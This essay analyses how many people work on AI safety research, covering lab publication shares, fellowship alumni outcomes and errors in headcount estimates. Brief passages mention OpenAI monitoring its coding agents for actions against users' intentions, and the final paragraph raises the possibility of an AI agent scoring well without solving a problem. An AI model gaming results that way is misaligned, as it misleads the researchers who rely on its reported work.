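Safety's share of published work fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke describes Anthropic's decline as very robust. He concludes that its reputation as the safety company comes mostly from "the 2023 era", and that people judging only by current output might rank it equal with OpenAI. He allows that the share of Anthropic's research devoted to safety may not have changed, and that its capabilities staff may just have become more vocal.

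The conclusion about equal rank is hard to reconcile with the institute's list, which has 20 safety publications from Anthropic in 2025 and nine from OpenAI. Finke calls the institute's index a much better version of his analysis. Safety's share of Anthropic's publications could still have fallen if its total output grew faster than its safety publications, which nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025.

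OpenAI's trend depends on only 59 posts in ten years, or about six a year. In a year with six posts, reclassifying one changes the safety share by 17 percentage points. Finke acknowledges that the 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap. He considers the biggest fault of his analysis to be that it treats every publication as equivalent, when a post on OpenAI's front page and an entry in DeepMind's index of papers mean different things.

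Readers pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website for alignment research, which Finke's program did not search. One reader used a language model to find examples and listed 15, most of them research posts, and said there were many others.

Omissions on that scale could make the safety share appear to fall when it hadn't. Suppose 60% of Anthropic's posts were about safety one year, and the next year its main site had 40 posts, 16 of them about safety. The share would seem to have fallen to 40%. But if the second site had 20 more safety posts that year, the true share would still be 60% (36 of 60). Without the second site's posts, Finke's data can't establish that Anthropic's share fell. He accepted the criticism, said he would have to add the site in a second version, and published his classifications so that others could check them.

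Another objection was that Google DeepMind publishes many science papers unrelated to its Gemini models. Those papers lower safety's share of its publications, but they don't show that the company neglects Gemini's safety. This is a bigger problem for comparing companies than for tracking DeepMind over time, unless the amount of science it publishes also changed.

The same reader questioned whether public data could answer the question. He thought the most important measure was the share of a lab's work on its most advanced language models that concerns safety, and labs publish very little of their research on making those models more capable. Finke said he would have expected successful results to appear after about six months. The reader replied that labs rarely share such research and that a meaningful answer would require private data.

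### How publication policy distorts the share

Suppose a lab spends a fraction *e* of its research effort on safety, and publishes a fraction *a* of its safety research and a fraction *b* of everything else. Safety's share of its publications is then:

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

Safety's share of a lab's published research equals the real share, *e*, only if the lab publishes safety research and other research at the same rate. The table shows three hypothetical labs. Each has 100 research projects of equal size, 20 of them on safety, and publishes 15 of its safety projects.

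| Policy on other research | Other projects published, out of 80 | Safety's share of publications |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes it as readily as safety research | 60 | 20% |
| Keeps most capabilities research secret | 10 | 60% |
| Keeps most capabilities research secret, but half of the 80 projects are science that it publishes freely | 35 | 30% |

All three labs put a fifth of their effort into safety. If the lab in the first row adopted the policy in the second row, safety's share of its publications would triple even if it did no more safety research.

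Changes in openness could explain why Finke found that the safety share of publications rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. Among the six companies it scored in 2023, 2024 and 2025, OpenAI fell from second place to sixth, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. If OpenAI also became more secretive about its capabilities research and Anthropic more open, their safety shares would move in the directions Finke found. But the index doesn't measure how much research companies publish, so this is only a possible explanation.

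In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made research harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and says researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

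An embargo delays papers but doesn't reduce the number that eventually appear. If a lab finishes one strategic paper a month and introduces a six-month embargo in January, it will publish none of that year's papers until July. It will publish six that year instead of 12, and 12 again the year after, even though it did the same amount of research in both years.

Google DeepMind's safety publications roughly follow this pattern, with nine in 2025 and seven in the first five months of 2026. The evidence that an embargo caused it is weak, because the numbers are small and the count had already fallen slightly in 2024. It is also unclear how many safety papers the company considered strategic.

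Other restrictions could stop papers from appearing at all. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats researchers' claims that the company held back work showing weaknesses in its own models or in OpenAI's. Safety evaluations are meant to find weaknesses, so this practice would probably affect them more than most research. Finke adds that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind seem to have more trouble getting resources or permission to publish, though this is second-hand and he gives no number.

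Companies also have reasons other than embarrassment to withhold safety research. Delaney and colleagues note that some safety research makes models more capable and so could help competitors, and that papers on robustness could help attackers get around a model's defences. Interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish, and good results help recruit technical staff. The labs' published safety work may therefore contain a larger share of interpretability, and a smaller share of robustness, than their safety research as a whole.

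Some safety work produces almost no papers. OpenAI has said publicly that it monitors its internal coding agents with a system that reviews their full conversations and reports actions that may conflict with a user's intentions or company policy. Building and operating such a system takes continuing effort, but it might add only one item to a list of publications.

A lab's publications can also make its effort look larger than it is. Anthropic funds outside fellows to work on safety questions for four months under the guidance of its staff, and researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentor participants in MATS. If a fellow does most of the research for a paper on the lab's website, a count like the one by Delaney and colleagues will still include the paper in the lab's total.

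Publication rules may affect where researchers work. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) reports that DeepMind's losses of staff to competitors worsened at about the time it tightened its rules. Researchers at Zeki, which supplied the data, think the tighter rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for people who want to do research. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because competitors had other ways to attract the same people, including pay.

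## Where safety researchers came from and went

Only records of individual careers can show where the labs' safety researchers came from. Most published records come from training programmes, so they cover newcomers much better than established researchers who changed employers.

The number of safety researchers at the labs changes in four ways:

L (later) = L (earlier) + *A* + *B* − *C* − *D*

- *A* is the number who arrived from non-lab safety work.
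- *B* is the number of newcomers to the field, such as graduates and engineers who used to work on something else.
- *C* is the number who left the labs for non-lab safety work.
- *D* is the number who gave up safety research, including those who took another kind of job at the same lab.

If researchers really moved into the labs, *A* should be much larger than *C*. Nobody has measured any of the four flows. There are only estimates of L, and McAleese's are 55 for 2022 and 90 for 2025. Many combinations of flows would produce that increase of 35:

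| | From non-lab work (*A*) | Newcomers (*B*) | To non-lab work (*C*) | Out of safety research (*D*) | Net transfer from non-lab work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly transfers | 45 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Mostly newcomers | 5 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| High turnover | 30 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

McAleese counted 222 safety researchers outside the labs in 2022. A net transfer of 40 people into the labs would be 18% of that number. That would be a serious loss for the groups they left, even though non-lab work as a whole grew.

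Fast growth at one lab doesn't show where its new researchers came from either. In a January 2026 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. The new hires could have come from Berkeley, from a rival lab or straight from a training programme.

### What MATS reports about its alumni

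MATS participants spend 12 weeks on research with a mentor, and most then continue for at least six months. While recruiting for its ninth programme in 2025, MATS said 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded organisations in the field. It gave no sample size or response rate with these figures.

There are three other figures, each for a different group of people:

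| Source | Alumni covered | In AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| MATS recruitment post, 2025 | Finished before 2025 | 80% |
| Alumni survey, third quarter of 2025 | 106 respondents | 95% |
| Kidd, January 2026 | All 446 | 80% |
| MATS website, September 2026 | All alumni, out of 631 participants | 75% |

The lower percentage on MATS's main web page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, doesn't show that fewer people now stay in the field. If both percentages apply to everyone who had taken part, the number in safety work rose from about 357 to about 473. About 63% of the 185 newest participants would then have been in safety work, which isn't surprising for people who had only just finished or were still in the programme.

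Kidd described the 80% as people with permanent jobs in AI safety, but he also told Cognitive Revolution that some were independent researchers living on grants.

None of these figures separates the frontier labs from other employers. MATS says that more than 200 alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". Three of the eight named employers are frontier labs, and they could employ 30 of these alumni or 170.

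The figure of 200 raises doubt about McAleese's headcount. His 2025 list has 195 technical researchers at seven of those eight employers (RAND isn't on it), and MATS alumni can't have held nearly all of those jobs. Either a large share of the 200 work at the unnamed employers or in other roles, or his estimates were too low.

The MATS alumni survey, which covers individual cohorts, received 123 replies. If MATS asked all of its roughly 446 alumni, about 28% answered, compared with 46% for an earlier alumni survey. An analysis of 106 replies found that 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation. The share ranged from 83% to 100% across cohorts, with no trend from older to newer ones. The analysis presents these results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, which fits with the lower figure of 80% for alumni in general.

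The same table has a "frontier lab" column whose percentages average 81%, but it can't be used to count lab employees. The analysis doesn't define the category, and most of the people in it must also be in the column for safety organisations. In the newest cohort, for example, 94% are at a safety organisation and 100% at a "frontier lab".

*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* gives a better breakdown for a small group, describing what 36 participants were doing by December 2024, within about five months of leaving. A third were independent researchers, 22% were doing PhDs, 17% had not found a job, 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 6% were building their skills in industry outside AI safety. If these percentages refer to all 36, about six people are unaccounted for. Even if all six had joined labs, independent researchers would outnumber them.

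A researcher's first job can be a misleading guide to where they end up, though. Johannes Treutlein took part in MATS in 2022, began a PhD at CHAI in Berkeley, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024, according to his profile on the MATS website. A survey five months after his programme would have counted him as working outside the labs.

It is also unclear whether alumni who join labs belong in *A* or *B*. Their median age is 27, and Kidd said about 20% have no bachelor's degree and about 15% already have a PhD. Many are therefore newcomers by any ordinary standard. But McAleese included MATS participants in the "Other" row of his 2022 count, so by his rule, someone who took part that year and then joined Anthropic moved from non-lab work to a lab. If a career in safety research starts with the first job after training, the same person is a newcomer. Because there are hundreds of alumni and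 only 35 additional lab researchers to explain, this choice alone could determine whether the labs seem to have depleted the rest of the field.

### Alumni of other programmes

Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* compares nine programmes using 647 LinkedIn profiles. About 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, the same proportion that MATS claims, and most of that 80% worked at non-profits.

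Clay calls these results directional. The profiles cover only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. AI tools extracted some of the data, and Clay decided case by case who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. A reader pointed out that the data included 218 people from MATS, while MATS claimed 446 alumni, and suspected that people who had left the field were less likely to list the programme. If the profiles cover half of all alumni and only 50% of the other half stayed in safety, the share for all alumni would be 65%.

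The finding about non-profits may not hold for technical researchers. GovAI and Talos, two programmes that prepare people for governance work, account for 180 of the entries, and few of their alumni would be candidates for a technical job at a lab.

When a reader asked how many alumni worked at frontier labs, Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team. These people trained for AI safety and then took other jobs at labs, so they are a loss to the field but don't add to L. The estimate doesn't include the number needed here, which is how many alumni joined the labs' safety teams.

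Other programmes report very different results. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and Talos reports 70% (58 of 83). BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term. Of 17 talent programmes, only two publish a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

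An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, three to four times the 604 technical researchers on McAleese's list for 2025. If 80% of them stayed, the field would gain at least 1,600 people in one year. At the 30% annual growth between McAleese's two counts, it would gain about 180. The gap is so large that the 80% figure almost certainly doesn't apply to the average fellowship in 2026. Many of the graduates probably come from short, part-time, remote or governance programmes, and others will continue a degree or job they never left.

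Some graduates are counted more than once because they completed more than one fellowship. In Clay's data, 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1% did another one afterwards. At ERA, a programme in Cambridge, 20.2% went on to a further fellowship. If an eighth of the 2026 graduates had already completed a fellowship, about 1,750 to 2,190 would be new.

The labs could thus fill a few dozen jobs, or a few hundred, from the large supply of trained newcomers, without hiring any established researcher from a university or non-profit. They may not have done so, because Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers have money and vacancies but find very few candidates good enough, partly because fast-growing teams need people who can soon manage others. A lab with that problem has a strong reason to recruit experienced researchers from outside groups.

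### Closures and individual moves

Three non-lab groups closed in 2024: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI's main technical programme and Sam Bowman's Alignment Research Group at New York University. McAleese had counted 28 researchers in these groups in 2022, or 13% of his non-lab total. The closures seem to strongly support the idea that the labs absorbed outside research, especially as Bowman now works at Anthropic.

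But a group's closure doesn't show that its members moved to labs. The 28 could have joined labs, moved to other universities and non-profits, or left for policy work. Bowman's move accounts for one of the eight people in his group's row, and there is no published list of where the other seven went.

Evan Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI in the summer of 2022 and has since moved to Anthropic. Thomas Larsen left MIRI to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project. MIRI has also taken on new people, including Naci Cankaya, who works on ways to verify international agreements about AI. This work reflects MIRI's own turn towards policy. The MATS website describes all three careers.

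The table shows how several moves would change the number of researchers at labs (L) and elsewhere (N):

| Person | From | To | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bowman | New York University | Anthropic | L +1, N −1 |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI | Anthropic | L +1, N −1 |
| Johannes Treutlein | CHAI | Anthropic | L +1, N −1 |
| Nina Panickssery | MATS | Anthropic | L +1, and N −1 if trainees count |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic | None |
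| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center | L −1, N +1 |
| Thomas Larsen | MIRI | Policy advocacy | N −1 |
| Jay Bailey | UK AI Security Institute | Arcadia Impact | None |

A dramatic departure can leave the totals almost unchanged. Leike left OpenAI's Superalignment team for Anthropic, where he now helps lead alignment science, so he still counts toward L. His former co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left to start his own AI company, and whether that reduced L depends on whether the company counts as a frontier lab.

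Higher pay gives researchers a reason to choose the labs, though the gap varies. Working without private data, Kidd roughly estimated pay at $350,000 for a junior software engineer at a lab and $100,000 to $170,000 for a research scientist at FAR.AI, a non-profit. But he believed METR, another non-profit, offered more than $300,000 for most roles. Some non-lab organisations can therefore compete for staff, at least at the junior level.

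Some safety researchers don't need to join a frontier lab to get capable models. Kidd said many interpretability researchers work happily on openly available models because these are now about as capable as the best models of a year or so earlier. He thought research on supervising stronger systems with weaker ones needed frontier models more. If he is right, the labs should attract more people from some specialities than from others, and a sample of interpretability researchers would give a poor estimate of how many safety researchers moved.

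A list of well-known moves can't provide a rate, because it includes the people who moved but not everyone who could have. The list is also biased. Journalists report it when a prominent researcher joins Anthropic, but hardly anyone writes about a researcher who stays at Berkeley for another year. Lesser-known people may move in either direction without public notice.

Three of the 13 alumni profiled on the MATS website (23%) work at a frontier lab, all at Anthropic. But MATS chose these people to attract applicants, and it may have favoured founders, people with famous employers, or those who wrote good testimonials. The share among all MATS alumni could therefore be 10% or 40%.

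### A study that could measure the flows

A better study would start with a fixed list of everyone who did technical safety research in 2022, regardless of where they went later. McAleese's list of organisations would be a good place to start. Archived team pages and the bylines on papers from that year would supply most of the names, though independent researchers and students would take more work to find.

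Researchers would then record each person's main job every year: safety research at a lab, other work at a lab, safety research outside a lab, policy, something else, or unknown. They would have to settle the definitions before looking at where people went. Otherwise they might, for example, count a PhD student as a safety researcher only if the student later joined Anthropic.

Following the 222 people in non-lab work would show how many of them had moved to labs. Following the 55 at labs would show how many had gone the other way or left the field. The result for non-lab researchers might look like this:

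| Job in 2025 | Hypothetical number |
|---|---|
| Non-lab safety research | 111 |
| Safety research at a lab | 27 |
| Policy, other lab work or another field | 40 |
| Unknown | 44 |
| Total | 222 |

In this example, 27 of the 178 people whose jobs are known (15%) had moved into lab safety research. The jobs of another 44 people are unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 12%, if none of them made that move, to 32%, if all of them did. Finding people without online profiles would improve the estimate more than adding new names to the list.

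Tracking the people on the 2022 list would not fully explain the labs' growth, because it would miss anyone who entered the field later. Panickssery took part in MATS in 2023 and then joined Anthropic, so she probably wouldn't be on the list. The study would also have to record the previous jobs of current lab researchers. Someone who spent 2023 and 2024 at a non-profit before joining OpenAI would count as an arrival from non-lab work, while a new graduate would count as a newcomer to the field.

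No one appears to have published such a study. Clay's data come closest, but they track programme alumni rather than established researchers, and at least half of those alumni are missing. Clay offers the raw data on request and suggests using them to find out which fellowships lead to particular labs and how many alumni remain in safety after one, two or three years. Kairos, a field-building organisation, is creating a database of programme participants and job applicants who agree to share their information. This could make newcomers much easier to track, but would still miss most people who were already working in 2022 and never applied to a programme.

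## How far counting errors could change the answer

In McAleese's counts, technical research grew by 118% between 2022 and 2025, and the labs' share of it fell from 20% to 15%. No plausible correction would erase growth that large. The fall in the labs' share is much less certain. It would disappear if McAleese had missed only about 40 people at the labs in 2025, or about 90 people elsewhere in 2022.

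### Estimates by other people

McAleese's first post collected several earlier estimates. A Vox article put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 50 in 2020, and a presentation put it at under 100 in 2021. For 2022, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum gave 100 to 200, and a LessWrong post gave about 150. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, suggested about 100. 80,000 Hours estimated 300, but that included governance and advocacy.

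Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised the 80,000 Hours figure to 400. The organisation's later estimates depend heavily on which risks it includes.

| Date | Estimate | Source | Scope | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 | Vox | Technical | Cited without a method |
| 2021 | Under 100 | Presentation | Technical | Cited without a method |
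| 2022 | About 100 | Todd | AI safety | Ten groups of about ten |
| 2022 | 100 to 200 | Effective altruism forum | Technical | Cited without a method |
| 2022 | About 150 | LessWrong | Technical | Cited without a method |
| 2022 | 300 (90% interval 100 to 1,500) | 80,000 Hours | All work on existential risk from AI | AI Watch, a database of people and organisations |
| 2022 | 277 | McAleese | Technical | List of organisations |
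| January 2023 | 400 (90% interval 200 to 1,000) | Hilton | All direct work on existential risk from AI | Average of three estimates |
| 2025 | 604 | McAleese | Technical | List of organisations |
| 2025 or later | Around 1,000 | 80,000 Hours | Alignment and control | Rough estimate |
| 2025 or later | A few thousand | 80,000 Hours | Major risks from AI | Rough estimate |

Estimates of the number of technical researchers in 2022 range from about 100 to about 300. This threefold difference is larger than the 2.2-fold growth McAleese found over the next three years, so combining one author's starting figure with another's final figure can produce very different growth rates. Todd's own estimates for the same year differ this much. He told McAleese that he had made his estimate of 100 off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth. He had since adopted a figure of 300, which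 he thought was more likely to be too high than too low.

The 80,000 Hours revision had a similar effect. The original estimate was 300 people, about two thirds of them technical, and Hilton's revised estimate was 400, about three quarters of them technical, so the technical count rose from about 200 to 300. Hilton said the revision was meant to be a better estimate and did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers. A reader who compared the two technical counts without knowing this would see 50% growth.

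Hilton combined three estimates of the technical work:

| Basis | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 76 to 536 |
| A method by Gavin Leech, which includes academic work on relevant topics | 580 | 125 to 1,848 |
| McAleese's list, slightly recategorised | 267 | 110 to 552 |

He took the geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, which gives about 312. The same calculation for governance gives about 107, and the two add up to roughly 400.

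The growth implied by McAleese's 604 for 2025 depends heavily on which of these figures it is compared with. The field tripled if the AI Watch figure is the starting point, but grew by only 4% if the Leech figure is. The Leech comparison is unfair, though, because its 580 includes academics whom McAleese's 2025 method would miss. Hilton also estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 800 people worked in supporting roles. Adding them to his 400 gives 1,200 people, more than the 1,100 technical and non-technical staff that McAleese counted in 2025, so comparing those totals could make a growing field seem to have shrunk.

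The estimates also agree partly because they share data. One of Hilton's three estimates comes from McAleese's list, so his total of about 300 technical researchers only weakly confirms McAleese's 277. The earlier 80,000 Hours figure relied on AI Watch. One reader said AI Watch left out several active researchers and whole organisations, including Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center.

### Wider definitions

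80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which Fenwick and Qureshi first published in July 2025 and someone later updated, starts with the 300 people of 2022, moves on to McAleese's 1,100 and then suggests "a few thousand" for major AI risks. If a few thousand means 3,000, the field seems to have grown tenfold. Including Hilton's revision, the increase has three parts:

| Change | From | To | Multiplied by | Reason |
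|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton's revision | 300 | 400 | 1.3 | A better estimate for the same year |
| 2022 to 2025 | 400 | 1,100 | 2.75 | Growth, a longer list and a wider definition of non-technical work |
| Present-day adjustment | 1,100 | 3,000 | 2.7 | People at organisations without the safety label, and a wider range of risks |

The middle row is the only one that includes real growth, which accounts for only part of its increase. The last row increases the total almost as much, although it covers the same period. 80,000 Hours accepts that not all of the few thousand people work on the risk that AI systems will seek power.

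80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives a narrower estimate, that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control and only tens on many of the other risks. These figures are hard to reconcile with a total of several thousand unless many people work on one or two of the other risks.

Todd wrote in a comment on his Substack that he was confident the number working on misalignment is in the "thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on his knowledge of the organisations. That is at least twice the 80,000 Hours figure for alignment and control. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, but had not published them. In spring 2026, there was still no reasonably reliable public count of everyone working full time on AI safety that year.

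### Academics without the safety label

The largest group missing from McAleese's lists is probably university researchers who work on relevant problems without calling their work AI safety. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* estimates that academics in neighbouring areas contribute at least on the same order as the effective altruism community. It notes that a single academic subfield is much bigger than the whole group of dedicated safety researchers, so a small fraction of that subfield's effort could be a large addition if work on the safety of present systems also helps with future ones.

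If a subfield has 5,000 researchers and 5% of their work is relevant, it contributes 250 FTEs, nearly as many as McAleese counted in the entire field in 2022. At 1%, it would contribute only 50. The result depends mostly on this percentage, which is hard to observe. The article expresses high confidence that the contribution is notable but low confidence in its particular estimates. Some readers also thought the academics' work was worth much less, and one of them would much rather have had the previous ten years of safety work from the effective altruism community than the work from outside it.

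Leech's method suggests a possible gap of 313 people, the difference between its estimate of 580 for 2022 and the estimate from McAleese's list. Some of that difference may come from overcounting at the listed organisations. Readers complained that Leech's own count had 40 people at MIRI when MIRI's staff page showed nine researchers, and 41 at CHAI when the centre had 24 staff, including visitors. If Hilton used those figures unchanged, these two organisations would account for 48 of the 313.

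McAleese's later list includes 143 people at organisations he overlooked in 2022, and 75 of them work in university groups, such as those of David Bau, Sharon Li and Dawn Song. He counted 68 university researchers in 2022, so adding these 75 would more than double that number. Some of the groups were probably smaller then, but he seems to have missed a large share even of the academic safety research that was close enough to his definition for him to include it later.

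Growth estimates also depend on whether this uncounted group grew or shrank. Vaipan, a forum user, asked whether anyone had updated the old figure of 400 people, and McAleese replied that he suspected academic safety work had grown faster than the number of people in new effective altruism organisations. This was only an impression, but the growth in ETO's paper counts supports it. If both are right, McAleese's lists understate the growth of non-lab work as well as its size.

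Changes in how academics describe themselves could have the opposite effect. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people react to a religious recruiter. A professor who worked on robustness might have avoided the safety label in 2022 and adopted it by 2025, once it was more respectable. McAleese would have missed the professor's group in the first count and found it in the second, even though its research hadn't changed.

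### Groups in China

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes one clearly Chinese group in its technical list, with 10 of the 604 FTEs, or 1.7%. China is better represented in the non-technical list, where the China AI Safety and Development Association and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance have 15 people between them. Given how quickly the number of Chinese safety papers has grown, 1.7% is almost certainly too low.

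Including researchers at Chinese universities and public institutes would increase N, the number of non-lab researchers. But some Chinese companies train very capable general-purpose models, and if they count as frontier labs, their safety staff would increase L, the number of lab researchers. Z.ai's reported team of more than 10 would raise L by at least 11%, if its product safety work qualifies as research. Counting the Chinese universities but not the companies would make the lab share too low.

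### Errors in the lab share

McAleese estimated that the three labs together had 55 people in 2022, with bounds of 15 and 150. If his figure of 222 researchers outside the labs is correct, the labs' share could be from 6% (15 of 237) to 40% (150 of 372). Either end of that range would require him to have been wrong in the same direction about all three labs. If his errors were independent, the labs would have had about 32 to 111 people, or 12% to 33% of the total.

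Errors in the other rows widen the range further. McAleese's lower and upper bounds for non-lab work add up to 84 and 408, and the most extreme combinations give a lab share of 4% or 64%. Neither extreme is credible, but the 2025 share of 15% is well inside even the narrowest of these ranges. Given his uncertainty about 2022, the lab share could have either risen or fallen since then.

For 2025 he gave no bounds, but it is possible to work out how wrong he would have to be. With 514 researchers outside the labs, the lab share matches its 2022 level when:

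L / 514 = 55 / 222, so L = 127

McAleese counted 90. If the labs really had 128 or more technical safety researchers, their share rose.

A constant percentage undercount has no such effect. If McAleese found only half the lab researchers in both years, the true numbers were 110 and 180, and the lab share still fell, from 33% to 26%. The share could have risen only if the undercount at the labs worsened relative to the undercount elsewhere. It rose if *u*/*v* grew by more than 41% between 2022 and 2025, where *u* is the true number of lab researchers divided by the number counted, and *v* is the same ratio for non-lab researchers.

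The 2025 count may well have missed some lab staff, since large, fast-growing companies are harder to count than small ones. For Google DeepMind, for example, McAleese's 2022 estimate fits the company's own account, but his 2025 estimate of 30 people is below the 41 to 69 that continued growth would imply. Correcting that figure alone would raise the labs' total to between 101 and 129 people and their share to between 16% and 20%. If the count also missed a few dozen people at Anthropic, the labs' corrected share would be above its 2022 level.

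Errors in the 2022 non-lab count could reverse the result too. If all 143 people at the overlooked organisations were already at work then, and none of them was in McAleese's "Other" row, the labs' share was 55 of 420, or 13%, in 2022 and rose slightly to 15% in 2025. If 92 of the 143 were missing from the 2022 count, the two shares would be equal. But the 2025 list also lacks almost all of the independent researchers and students who made up "Other". Adding 80 of them would lower the 2025 share to 13%, the same as the 2022 share with all 143 included.

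### Combining the largest lab estimate with the non-lab list

Glass.ai's count of 373 full-time safety staff at four labs is the largest published figure for L. The table shows the lab share with that figure and three smaller ones, and with three possible totals for non-lab work. The larger non-lab totals reflect the reader's suggestion that the number of people McAleese missed was 50% to 100% of the number he counted.

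| Lab researchers | 514 non-lab | 771 non-lab (50% more) | 1,028 non-lab (twice as many) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, McAleese's count | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| 127, the number that matches the 2022 share | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| 187, half of Glass.ai's figure | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| 373, all of Glass.ai's figure | 42% | 33% | 27% |

The 42% in the last row combines mismatched counts, McAleese's 514 from September 2025 and Glass.ai's 373 from March 2026. If the non-lab count kept growing at the 32% a year implied by McAleese's two counts, it would have reached about 591 by March 2026, which lowers the share to 39%. Glass.ai also included xAI but not Meta, though the five people McAleese counted at Meta make little difference.

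The difference in definitions matters more. Glass.ai's definition was much broader than McAleese's, and his list leaves out most of the equivalent people at universities and ordinary companies. If 34% of the 373 people Glass.ai counted met his definition, that would be 127 people, and the lab share would be the same as in 2022. Allowing for non-lab growth until March 2026 raises the required proportion to 39%. Published team descriptions don't show the true proportion, but a third is not an especially high threshold for staff who work on safety full time.

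Doubling the non-lab total lowers the labs' share to 27%, still above the 20% of 2022. If all 373 people at the labs are counted, it would take about 1,500 non-lab researchers to bring the share down to 20%, almost three times as many as McAleese found. That is possible if thousands of people work on misalignment, as Todd believes, but his figure may include policy staff.

Any correction for missing academics has to apply to both years, even if its size differs. The 27% estimate looks cautious because it allows for many uncounted people outside the labs, but comparing it with 20% in 2022 assumes that nearly all of them entered the field after that year. If the 2022 count also missed half the people outside the labs, the lab share that year was only 11%, and the rise to 27% would be proportionally larger than the rise from 20% to 42%.

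### Errors in total growth

If the total had been 604 technical researchers throughout, McAleese's 2022 list would have missed 327 of them and covered only 46% of the field.

Even that assumes he missed nobody in 2025. If the true number in 2025 was higher, the undercount in 2022 has to be much larger to cancel the growth:

| People missed in 2025, relative to the count | True total in 2025 | People he must have missed in 2022 for no growth | Relative to the 2022 count |
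|---|---|---|---|
| None | 604 | 327 | 118% |
| 50% | 906 | 629 | 227% |
| 100% | 1,208 | 931 | 336% |

His upper bounds for 2022 also imply growth, provided that he listed all the organisations. They add up to 558 researchers, which would mean the field grew by 8%. Adding the 143 people at overlooked organisations raises the total to 701, which would mean it shrank by 14%. But that total requires him to have undercounted every listed organisation by as much as he thought plausible. If his errors were independent, the upper end for the listed organisations is about 375. Adding the 143 people gives 518, and the field would still have grown by 17%.

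McAleese may also have counted too many people in 2025. A stricter count would drop MATS, Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety, Apart and the "AI security" category, leaving 505 people. Treating 2022 the same way means removing Apart's four people and adding the 102 at the remaining overlooked organisations, for a total of 375. Growth then falls from 118% to 35%. The total would have stayed flat only if he had missed another 130 people in 2022, at places on neither list.

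Uncounted academics seem to be the most obvious source of counting error, since Leech's method suggests there were about 313 more researchers than McAleese's list contained. But most of them presumably kept working in 2023. Suppose 1,000 uncounted academics did relevant research in both years. The total would have grown 26%, from 1,277 to 1,604. Adding a large constant group lowers the percentage growth but doesn't change the number of people the field gained.

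The field could have shrunk overall only if the part McAleese didn't count lost more than 327 people between 2022 and 2025, at a time when ETO found a sharp rise in safety papers and academics were becoming more willing to take alignment seriously. Many people could have moved from uncounted university groups into listed organisations, which would inflate the growth in McAleese's count. But such moves could explain all of that growth only if hundreds of people moved and universities didn't replace them.

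The result is less certain for narrow definitions of safety research. McAleese's second list includes work on jailbreaks, robustness and misuse, so the number of people working directly on aligning superintelligent AI could have followed a different trend from the total. If, for example, 100 of the 277 researchers did that work in 2022 and 80 of the 604 did in 2025, it would have shrunk by a fifth while the field more than doubled. Neither list classifies individuals finely enough to rule this out.

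### AI agents and computing power

A correct headcount could still misrepresent how much research people do. An FTE count counts a researcher who writes every line of code the same as one who directs a group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* reports that Anthropic built Cowork, a version of its coding tool for people who aren't developers, in under two weeks, with its Claude Code agent writing most of the code. If safety researchers can work similarly, a team could do more research with the same number of people, or the same amount with fewer.

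How much more depends on the parts of the work that agents don't speed up. If agents take over a fraction *p* of a project and do it *k* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Suppose coding and running experiments take 60% of a researcher's time and agents do them ten times faster. The project then takes 46% of the original time, making it about 2.2 times faster, because choosing the question, checking the results and deciding what they mean still take as long as before. Checking may take longer, because someone has to make sure that an agent hasn't scored well without solving the problem.

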